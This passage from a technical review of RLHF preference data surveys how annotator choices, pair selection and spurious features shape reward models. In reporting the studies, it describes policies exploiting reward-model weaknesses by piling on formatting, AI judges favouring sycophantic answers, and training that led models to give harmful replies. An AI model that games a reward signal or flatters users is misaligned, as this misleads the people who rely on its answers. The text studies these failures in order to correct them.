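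On LMArena, a response that refused won only about a third of the time at equal length. The feature covers refusals in general, including any unnecessary ones that a user might reasonably vote against. But in the pairs with the largest values for this feature, Movva and colleagues found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the competing models often produced unsafe text. Voters almost always chose the unsafe text in those pairs. The preference for sexual content persisted when the researchers controlled for refusals and when they removed pairs containing an explicit refusal, so votes against refusals don't fully explain it.

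HH-RLHF annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. A developer may well want to reward direct answers to questions that a model can answer, but a reward model could learn from these labels to penalise uncertainty everywhere, including where the honest answer is "I don't know". Movva and colleagues connect the annotators' preference to an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

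Movva and colleagues examined the response pairs behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. When a user asked what to wear to a formal event, one response suggested a classic tuxedo and the other suggested renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner wanted to build a website, one response gave advice about defining its purpose and the other about hosts that run on renewable energy. The request for diverse answers may have led the model to bring up sustainability in such conversations. Political preference seems a less likely explanation for the result, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

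In these examples the annotators seem to have been responding to relevance, which is an intended feature. The regression can't measure relevance because the embeddings leave out the prompt, so it gives mentions of sustainability a negative weight instead. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) similarly criticises this kind of method because the weight on a feature typically stays fixed whatever the input. A reward model reads the prompt and could learn that sustainability matters in a question about home insulation but not in one about tuxedos. It would need enough pairs in which sustainability was relevant to learn this, and without them it might penalise every mention.

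However, some of the effect could reflect annotators' taste rather than irrelevance, because its size varied with their politics and country.

### What the effects leave open

All these effects are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A preference for small classes would explain that choice as well as a preference for names early in the alphabet. If the models that use more Markdown on LMArena also give better answers, answer quality accounts for some of the 19 points.

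The main regressions control for length but no other feature. This keeps the effect of length from being attributed to another feature, but it also means that the table doesn't show how much annotators liked long answers. The effect of one feature can still be attributed to another. To test this, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression with length. Of the 50 features, 43 remained significant, so most were not merely duplicates of the others. Qualities that none of the features capture could still explain part of any effect, and separating those requires controlled tests that change one feature at a time.

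Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. The list of features is therefore useful as a warning about what a reward model might learn, but it doesn't give the learned weights, which also depend on how the features are correlated.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Each autoencoder learned its own features, so Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features to compare the datasets. They had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated the effects as before, controlling for length.

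Many features that raised a response's predicted win rate in one dataset lowered it in another. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, but disliking that tone was the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit users favoured critical comments that emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked such responses. But direct, relevant answers and structured formatting tended to win across the datasets.

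Most of these reversals are unsurprising given where the data came from. For example, a joke that earns upvotes on a forum can be irritating when it comes from an assistant. But developers often mix several datasets to train one reward model, and the usual loss treats each label as evidence about a single set of scores. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

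Refusals are one example of this conflict. Responses that refuse won about 35% of the time on LMArena, while in HH-RLHF those that refused violent or illegal requests won about 57%. These features are not exactly the same, but if a reward model could not distinguish them and was trained on equal numbers of each kind of pair, it would learn that refusals win about 46% of the time. That is close to indifference, which neither group of annotators showed. Changing the proportions would move the result towards one group's preference or the other's, so the choice of how much of each dataset to include would affect how the model scores refusals.

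If the requests differ, a reward model that reads the prompt can do better, for example by learning to reward refusals of violent requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. If the requests are alike, nothing in the text shows which annotators to follow. Movva and colleagues infer the danger from the measured conflicts and don't test it by training on mixed data.

### Flipping the labels

Researchers tested a remedy on the LMArena data. They took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained a Llama 3.2 3B reward model on the modified data. The swaps affected a small part of the dataset, which came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

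The researchers tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which it has to score the best response above several others. With the original labels, it was right on 8.9% of the safety items, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels flipped, its accuracy on those items rose to 46.2%. Its results on other skills, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

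Flipping a pair's label is a stronger intervention than deleting the pair, because it removes a vote against refusals and also adds one in favour. The new label records what the developer wants instead of what the voter chose. This is consistent with treating safety as an intended feature, but the label no longer measures human preferences.

Even after the change, the reward model got more than half of the safety items wrong. The experiment also did not include training a policy, so the 37-point gain is in ranking prepared responses, not responses that an optimised policy would write.

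The same votes can determine which model looks best. When Movva and colleagues flipped 1,000 labels and recalculated the LMArena ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Where annotators differ most

An average preference can hide disagreement among a dataset's annotators. Community Alignment records which annotator made each comparison and has many comparisons from each, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much a feature's effect varied from person to person.

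Annotators differed most in how much they preferred prose paragraphs or lists. The standard deviation of this preference across annotators was 0.42, almost twice the 0.22 of the next most variable feature. Prose was the least popular feature in the dataset on average, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred it to lists. The preference also varied with age, gender and education.

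They then fitted a separate weight on this one feature for each frequent annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. Predictions on the annotator's other conversations improved slightly, with AUC rising by up to 1.1%. This did not require personalising anything political, so a developer could let people choose paragraph formatting without also giving them answers that match their existing opinions.

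### Other ways to audit preference data

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also looks for preferences without a predefined list. It prompts a language model to propose principles that could explain individual choices, groups similar proposals, and uses AI annotators to test how well the resulting principles explain the labels. It studies only expressed preferences, so it can't show what a dataset fails to measure.

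Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI* were significant. With both sets in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the older method, missed the preferences for Markdown and unsafe content on LMArena and tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question with specifics. It did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four from the autoencoder. Counting significant features favours methods that produce many narrow ones, and Movva and colleagues suggest that the two methods could complement each other.

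In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined reward model scores as well as labels. They used a fixed list of two "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features were present in each HH-RLHF conversation. The researchers then regressed the scores of two reward models on these marks, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF.

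Training on HH-RLHF raised the estimated effect of harmlessness on a response's score from −0.85 to 2.09. It lowered the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so preference data can weaken the reward for a spurious feature as well as create one. The method used a fixed list of features, so it could not have found unexpected preferences such as the dislike of sustainability. But it measured what a reward model had learned, whereas analyzing labels only allows a prediction.

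The reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels cause part of the mismatch, though the models could also apply similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness that differ from the annotators'.

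## How does the choice of prompts and responses shape the signal?

Annotators can only choose between the responses in front of them. Before they see a pair, someone has picked the prompt, the models that write the responses, the number of candidate responses and the rule for pairing them. These choices can put a spurious feature into the data, or leave out the comparisons that would have exposed one.

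### Choosing the prompts

A prompt is useful for comparisons only if the responses to it differ in quality. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a filter around this idea in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*. For each prompt, they used an existing reward model to score one answer from GPT-4 and one from the model they wanted to improve. They kept the prompt only if that model scored below GPT-4 by more than a set margin, which removed about 10% of prompts. The filter directs annotators' time to prompts where the model has room to improve, but it can't find weaknesses that the existing reward model misses.

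Other teams look for prompts that are easy to judge. For part of its experiments, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selected prompts with a clear intent and an objectively better answer, and excluded creative writing and questions that require expert knowledge. Labels on such prompts should be more consistent, but a reward model trained only on these prompts would have to score stories and specialist advice without any training comparisons of either.

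A policy can also improve less when its prompts differ from those used to train the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 across nine benchmarks. It reached between 59.5 and 60.7 with competent reward models from its own model family whose training data covered its prompts. With two reward models from the same family trained only on another collection, Skywork, it reached 57.0 and 58.5. The paper attributes this gap to the prompts, but Skywork also has different responses and labels, and less than a third as many comparisons.

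### The policy's own responses or borrowed ones

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it has seen compared, and optimisation moves the policy away from such responses. A result in *Chasing the Tail* helps to show how far. If the reward model's scores for the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then under the exact solution to the training objective, 15% of the optimised policy's responses come from the top-scoring tenth at β = 1, and 63% at β = 0.1. But only one in a hundred random pairs from the starting model has both responses in that tenth.

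The paper proves that, under strong optimisation, ranking errors among the best responses do the most damage. In its calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly still gave nearly the best possible results under moderate optimisation.

One remedy is to keep collecting on-policy comparisons as the policy improves, which is slow and expensive. Another is to use good responses from a stronger model. *Chasing the Tail* tested this on medical questions. It generated response pairs with either Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy's starting model, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used GPT-4.1 to label them. It then trained a reward model, followed by a policy, on each set. GPT-4.1 also judged the final policies against a stronger version of Qwen3-8B, and HealthBench was used to grade their answers against criteria curated by experts.

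| Source of the compared responses | Win rate of the trained policy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on the better responses led to a worse policy. Adding those responses to the on-policy pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, so the researchers suspected that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 preferred.

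*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, supports the same conclusion. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on its own responses. With responses from another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative.

But on-policy data is not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using the same AI judge to label all the pairs. They measured each model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests. One round of training on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for training on responses from other models. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points with its own responses and 12.7 with those from other models. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, lost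 1.6 points with its own responses and gained 0.2 with those from other models.

After one round of training on responses from other sources, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from a round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from a second round on responses from other sources. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse responses first and good ones later. They define these two stages by which kind of data works better, so the stages mostly describe the pattern rather than explain it. A likely reason for the pattern is that a weak model seldom writes a good answer for annotators to prefer.

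The model that a reward model is built from also matters. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at picking one answer out of 16. But the Tulu policy trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though the reward models' training data included the policy's prompts. The paper calls these reward models "off-policy" because of the model they were built from, not because of who wrote the compared responses.

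### When the writer's style predicts the label

A common shortcut is to take the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from the model in training, with no annotator at all. Every habit that separates the two writers then predicts the label. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what the policy learns in that case. Write π_w for the distribution of preferred responses and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the ideal DPO policy is

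π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

A reward model trained on the same pairs would learn the score log(π_w/π_l), apart from a constant for each prompt. A response scores well if the preferred writer would produce it more often than the rejected writer would, and neither formula includes the response's quality.

Suppose the strong model opens 40% of its answers with "Great question" and the other model opens 2% of its answers that way. If the answers differ in no other way, a policy that used the phrase 10% of the time would come to use it 78% of the time at β = 1, and almost always at β = 0.1. If annotators judged the pairs without caring about the phrase, and chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time, the policy would use the phrase 29% of the time at β = 1. Annotators' labels therefore weaken the effect of a model's writing habits but don't remove it.

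Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that such habits can undermine safety training. They used 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, built preference pairs in several ways, and trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the reply the worst rating for harm. The last column gives the average across the six models.

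| Preferred response | Rejected response | Who decided | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model in training | Fixed rule | 54% |
| A larger open model | Model in training | Fixed rule | 55% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Best from the model in training | Worst from the same model | Reward model | 14% |

When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses with almost no errors. The models could easily fit the labels without learning what makes an answer safe. For general prompts, these ways of building pairs gave nearly identical results on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

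The first and last rows differ in two ways, because the fixed rule prefers GPT-4o's answer even when the other answer is safer. The last two rows both use a reward model's judgement and differ by only eight points, so much of the damage may come from the fixed rule.

Removing the obvious differences between preferred and rejected responses did not help. One set of pairs produced 51% harmful replies. The rate was 49% when Wang and colleagues matched the average length of the responses, 60% when they stripped out formatting marks and 53% when they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, changes of a few points could be chance. The harmful replies apparently came from cues that had not been controlled.

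Using one model to write both responses doesn't fully prevent superficial differences between them. *Icon²* (2025) warns that telling the model to be helpful for the preferred response and unhelpful for the rejected one can leave superficial marks on the text, as can using different sampling settings. Separately, *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank the outputs of the model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

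### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than its own. The paper begins with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
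|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

No response in the preference data had more than three headings, yet the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. A difference of one heading between responses was enough to teach the model to add headings without limit. Such extrapolation is encouraging when the model learns to improve quality, but worrying when it learns to exaggerate a spurious feature.

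Geng and colleagues then applied the idea at scale. The Tulu 3 recipe draws responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o to score them, which costs about $10,000. They replaced these responses and scores with pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer was always preferred over the 1.5-billion-parameter version's. Training on these pairs raised Tulu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

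These pairs also come from two different models and are labeled by a fixed rule, an arrangement that failed in the safety experiments. It may have worked here because both Qwen models come from the same family and probably write alike, or because neither is the model being trained, so the labels don't push that model away from its own style.

To explain why weak pairs can work, Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that learns from two weak teachers. The better teacher's advantage moves the learner towards the truth, while in high dimensions the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the learner's own and so rarely reinforce them. This argument doesn't cover consistent differences in style. If the larger model always wrote more headings, the learner would learn to write more headings as well as better responses.

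Pan and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the preferred response. Also starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, they built datasets in which the preferred response had a high or low score and the gap between its score and the rejected response's was large or small. At a similar gap, using higher-scoring preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. With the preferred responses held fixed, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

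The two findings may be compatible. Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains when the preferred responses were much worse than what the model could already write, and little benefit from making them better than that. The poorer responses in the other study could have been below the model's own level. Those experiments trained policies directly, so they don't show how well a separate reward model would learn from the same weak pairs.

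Sampling more candidates can produce a better preferred response. If a judge ranks them perfectly, the best of two falls on average at the 67th percentile of the model's output, the best of four at the 80th and the best of sixteen at the 94th. The choice of rejected response seems to matter less. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar results whether the best candidate was paired with the worst or with a random one.

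### How wide the quality gap should be

Annotators agree when one response is far better, but their agreement reveals little new. Choosing between two close responses depends on finer distinctions, but the individual labels are noisy. If the true win rate is 55%, it takes about 400 votes to distinguish it from an even split with reasonable confidence, compared with about 20 votes if it is 73%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response wins with probability p, a single label carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about the score gap between the two responses. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at a 90% win rate and about 0.01 at 99%, so each label is most informative about the gap when the responses are closely matched.

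Different pairs are best for learning how much a *feature* matters. If two responses differ by Δ on that feature and on nothing else, a label carries information Δ²p(1 − p) about the feature's weight, where p is the probability that the better response wins. A larger difference helps until the outcome becomes too predictable. The information peaks at a score gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Developers who want to know whether annotators value accuracy should therefore compare answers that differ clearly in accuracy, but not a perfect answer with nonsense.

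Responses that differ greatly in quality tend to differ in many ways at once, including length and organisation. Pairs of similar quality are more likely to involve trade-offs between features, which help a reward model separate each feature's effect on the preference.

Experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest roughly how large the quality gap between paired responses needs to be. They made 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen models of seven sizes, and used GPT-4o to rate the responses from one to five. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two small-gap datasets, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were labelled as better than those of the 32- or 14-billion one, made the policy worse than before training. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and training made the policy less likely to produce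 either.

Some teams filter out pairs whose ratings are either equal or very far apart. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses on the same kind of scale, then removed ties and pairs with extreme gaps, such as five against one. The filter discarded nearly 60% of pairs, and human reviewers rejected almost half of the rest. After the human review, average accuracy on four preference benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 68.3% for a 13-billion-parameter reward model and from 70.4% to 71.4% for a 65-billion-parameter one, even though both were trained on fewer pairs. These gains show the effect of the human review, not of the choice of rating gap. Removing ties also has a drawback, since they can teach a reward model that extra length alone doesn't make a response better.

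*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a way to measure how hard a pair is without a separate rater. It uses the score that DPO implicitly assigns to each response, computed from a DPO-trained model and its starting checkpoint.

### Choosing pairs as the labels arrive

Teams can also use earlier labels to decide what to compare next. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss tournament from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Its method picks the pairs with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and stops when no informative pairs remain.

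In a simulation with 100 items, each with a hidden value, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 to recover the hidden values better than the method did.

Savings of that size may not carry over to language models. The simulation compared the same 100 items repeatedly and estimated a separate value for each, whereas a reward model sees most responses once and has to generalise from their text. The adaptive method also needs each round of labels before it can choose the next pairs.

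Adaptive selection could even preserve a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature. If the model wrongly predicts with near certainty that longer answers win, it will give a short correct answer little chance against a long wrong one. The method will then skip the pair as uninformative, although its label would expose the mistake. Labeling some randomly chosen pairs as well is a cheap precaution.

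### Asking one model for different answers

Pair selection can't help if all the candidates are alike. Zhang and colleagues began building Community Alignment by checking whether ordinary sampling offers people a real choice. Their example is a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, comparing them can't measure this preference.

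The researchers commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four responses to each. One was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three so that two were at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced between them. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

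In every country, people's choices spread across all four combinations of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores combined secular-rational and self-expression values, compared with only 41% of people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values.

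Some of the spread among people is probably chance. Each person's score on a dimension is based on only about seven choices, and the main analysis left out the times they chose the ordinary Llama reply. But chance wouldn't explain why the models' scores are all in one corner while people's scores centre near the balanced position.

This severely limits which values appear in preference data. Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled responses included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival response. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, the 15% figure would imply that about 4% of single responses were traditional, and it would take 23 independent samples for a 60% chance of seeing one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably produce more varied values.

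To solve this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for all four responses in a single request and instructed it to "represent diverse values". The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to repeat itself. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

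To test whether this changed what a model could learn, the researchers made three sets of candidate responses to the prompts from PRISM: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses that the same Llama model wrote jointly. GPT-4o, acting as if it held a particular value, labelled each set, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the labels. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat the original model at expressing that value only about half the time, close to chance. Models trained on the jointly written set won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o was both the labeller and the final judge, the test isolates the effect of the candidates but doesn't show how well models would learn real annotators' values.

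Community Alignment uses the same approach. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three jointly written responses and one ordinary Llama reply. Some first prompts were preset so that many people would judge the same responses. Annotators wrote the other first prompts and all later prompts in the conversations, which lasted two to four turns.

Deliberately varying the responses can bring in values that have nothing to do with the question, as with the advice about sustainable formal wear. The ordinary reply also comes from a different instruction than the other three, so it may differ from them in style as well as values.

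Even with careful annotators, each way of choosing comparisons leaves something unmeasured:

| Choice | What the labels can reveal | What they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the policy handles badly | Where it has room to improve | Harm to what it already does well |
| The policy's own responses | Which of its habits people prefer | Good qualities it never produces |
| Preferred responses from a stronger model | That one writer is better overall | Whether substance or style won |
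| Wide quality gaps | Which errors are serious | How to trade one good quality for another |
| Narrow quality gaps | Those trade-offs, given enough labels | How bad a rare, serious error is |
| Deliberately different candidates | Values that ordinary samples leave out | Small differences among the policy's usual answers |

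## Which surface features do reward models overvalue?

Annotators often choose the longer or better-formatted of two answers, so a reward model that favours such answers may simply reflect what people like. It overvalues a feature only when it favours that feature more than people do. To check this, researchers need two measurements on the same pairs of answers, in which one version has the feature and the other lacks it:

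overvaluation = (share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher) − (share in which people prefer that version)

Researchers use counterfactual pairs to measure how much reward models overvalue a surface feature, because ordinary preference pairs can't provide this measurement. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature.

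### People and reward models on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning flattering agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly a poor one.

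GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature. For length, the researchers prompted it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Rewriting can also change a text in other ways, such as smoothing its wording, and a comparison with the original answer would include those changes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and they compared the two rewrites. The side effects of rewriting should appear in both versions and roughly cancel.

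Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Recruited participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, which required expert knowledge. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
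|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | roughly 10–30% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Sycophancy | below the human rate | about 50% |

(The human range for vagueness is an inference from the average gaps that the paper gives before and after retraining.)

Compared with people, the reward models overvalued length and jargon by about 26 percentage points each, and vagueness by at least as much. They favored structure most often, but they didn't overvalue it, because people favored it just as often. The reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, which would seem almost unbiased if 50% were treated as neutral, but people rejected that version in four pairs out of five.

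The human rates for length and jargon come from about 90 pairs each, so each has a margin of error of eight to ten points either way. Judges disagreed especially often about the length pairs. The paper's agreement figure implies that all three chose the same answer in only about one pair in six. Even so, gaps of 26 points are too large to be explained by chance.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement about individual answers. The reward models went against the human majority in 12.6% of pairs on structure, 40.6% on sycophancy, and more than half on jargon. If two judges independently picked the jargon version 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, they would disagree on 49% of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

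Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than humans did. Using them to label comparisons could have trained a reward model to overvalue flattery, even though the four reward models in the study did not overvalue it.

### From the labels to the scores

To look for the source of the gaps, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. A structured response won 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and a response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to reward both features.

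The preference for length is harder to trace. On the edited pairs, the difference in length had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward models' choices but −0.09 with human choices. Its correlation with the training labels was similarly weak, so a general tendency for longer answers to win in the training data can't explain the models' preference. The preference might come from the language model underneath the reward model, or from the way length varies with other features in the data.

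Some of the contrast comes from how preferences are counted. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. A reward model that had learned exactly this gap would score the jargon version higher in every pair that differed in nothing else, giving a preference rate of 100%, because the count ignores the size of the gap. A high rate therefore does not prove that the reward model exaggerated the preference in its labels. Even so, at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.18 would lead a policy that started out producing both versions equally often to produce the jargon version nearly six times as often as the plain one.

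### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. For each feature, such as padding, vagueness or jargon, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons.

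| Feature | Change in how often reward models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Only the improvements in agreement for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. After the training on length, the reward models chose the longer version less often but were hardly better at predicting which long answers people would reject. The training on structure and sycophancy moved the models away from people's preferences, because they had not overvalued either feature to begin with. In every added pair, the rejected answer is the one with the feature, so training on these pairs lowers the feature's score with nothing to indicate where to stop. A developer would have to measure the gap between the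 model's preference for a feature and people's before deciding whether to use the pairs.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference rates to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%.

### Bold text, lists and online training

Formatting is easier to edit cleanly than vagueness, because a program can remove the bold from an answer without changing its words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers that had one of six format patterns and removed it, making 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each pattern. One reward model, FsfairX, preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately,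 was neutral on lists (50.5%) but preferred bold text in 98% of pairs.

The paper treats 50% as the unbiased rate and has no human judgements of these edited pairs, so its figures show strong preferences but not how far they exceed readers' own. The 89.5% for structure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would count as a severe bias by this standard, even though people chose the structured version just as often.

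A small amount of data can create such a preference. In the next experiment, the researchers removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set of 71,600 comparisons, then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the unformatted one. Without the additions, the reward model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. The rate rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7% (at most about 500 pairs). For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs have an unusually large effect because the two responses differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the format, and no remaining pairs contradict them.

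In reinforcement learning, a policy can raise its score more easily by adding lists than by improving its answers. Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model in three training methods. Offline DPO sampled answers to 60,000 prompts from the starting model, labeled them with the reward model, and trained on them once. Online DPO split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also used newly sampled and scored answers throughout training. Both online methods produced more bold text and lists than offline DPO. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts led to about as much formatting as offline DPO on all 60,000, and later rounds added more.

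The paper's explanation is that online methods keep exploring and so find the reward model's weaknesses more efficiently. Its online DPO runs also replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest policy after every round. If each round reached the exact solution with the same reward, three rounds would give

π₃(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(3r(x, y)/β)

which equals a single round with β a third as large. If a list is worth 0.2 at β = 0.1, the odds of using one rise by a factor of 7 after one round and about 400 after three. Some of the amplification may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty, which developers can control separately from the sampling.

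Deleting formatted pairs removed 57% of the dataset and lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 83.1% to 75.5%. A reward model with one output for quality and another for formatting worked better. After a small change to handle batches without formatting, this model reduced the preferences for bold text and lists to 50.5% and 53%, and its safety accuracy was 82.9%.

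### Tests against known answers

People's choices are a poor test of whether a reward model overvalues features that mislead people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggested that readers are more likely to believe a confident statement, and found in experiments that assertive wording strongly biased annotators' judgements of factual accuracy. A reward model could match such annotators perfectly and still reward misplaced confidence.

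In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used correctness as the standard instead. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of their questions came from mathematics and knowledge tests with known answers.

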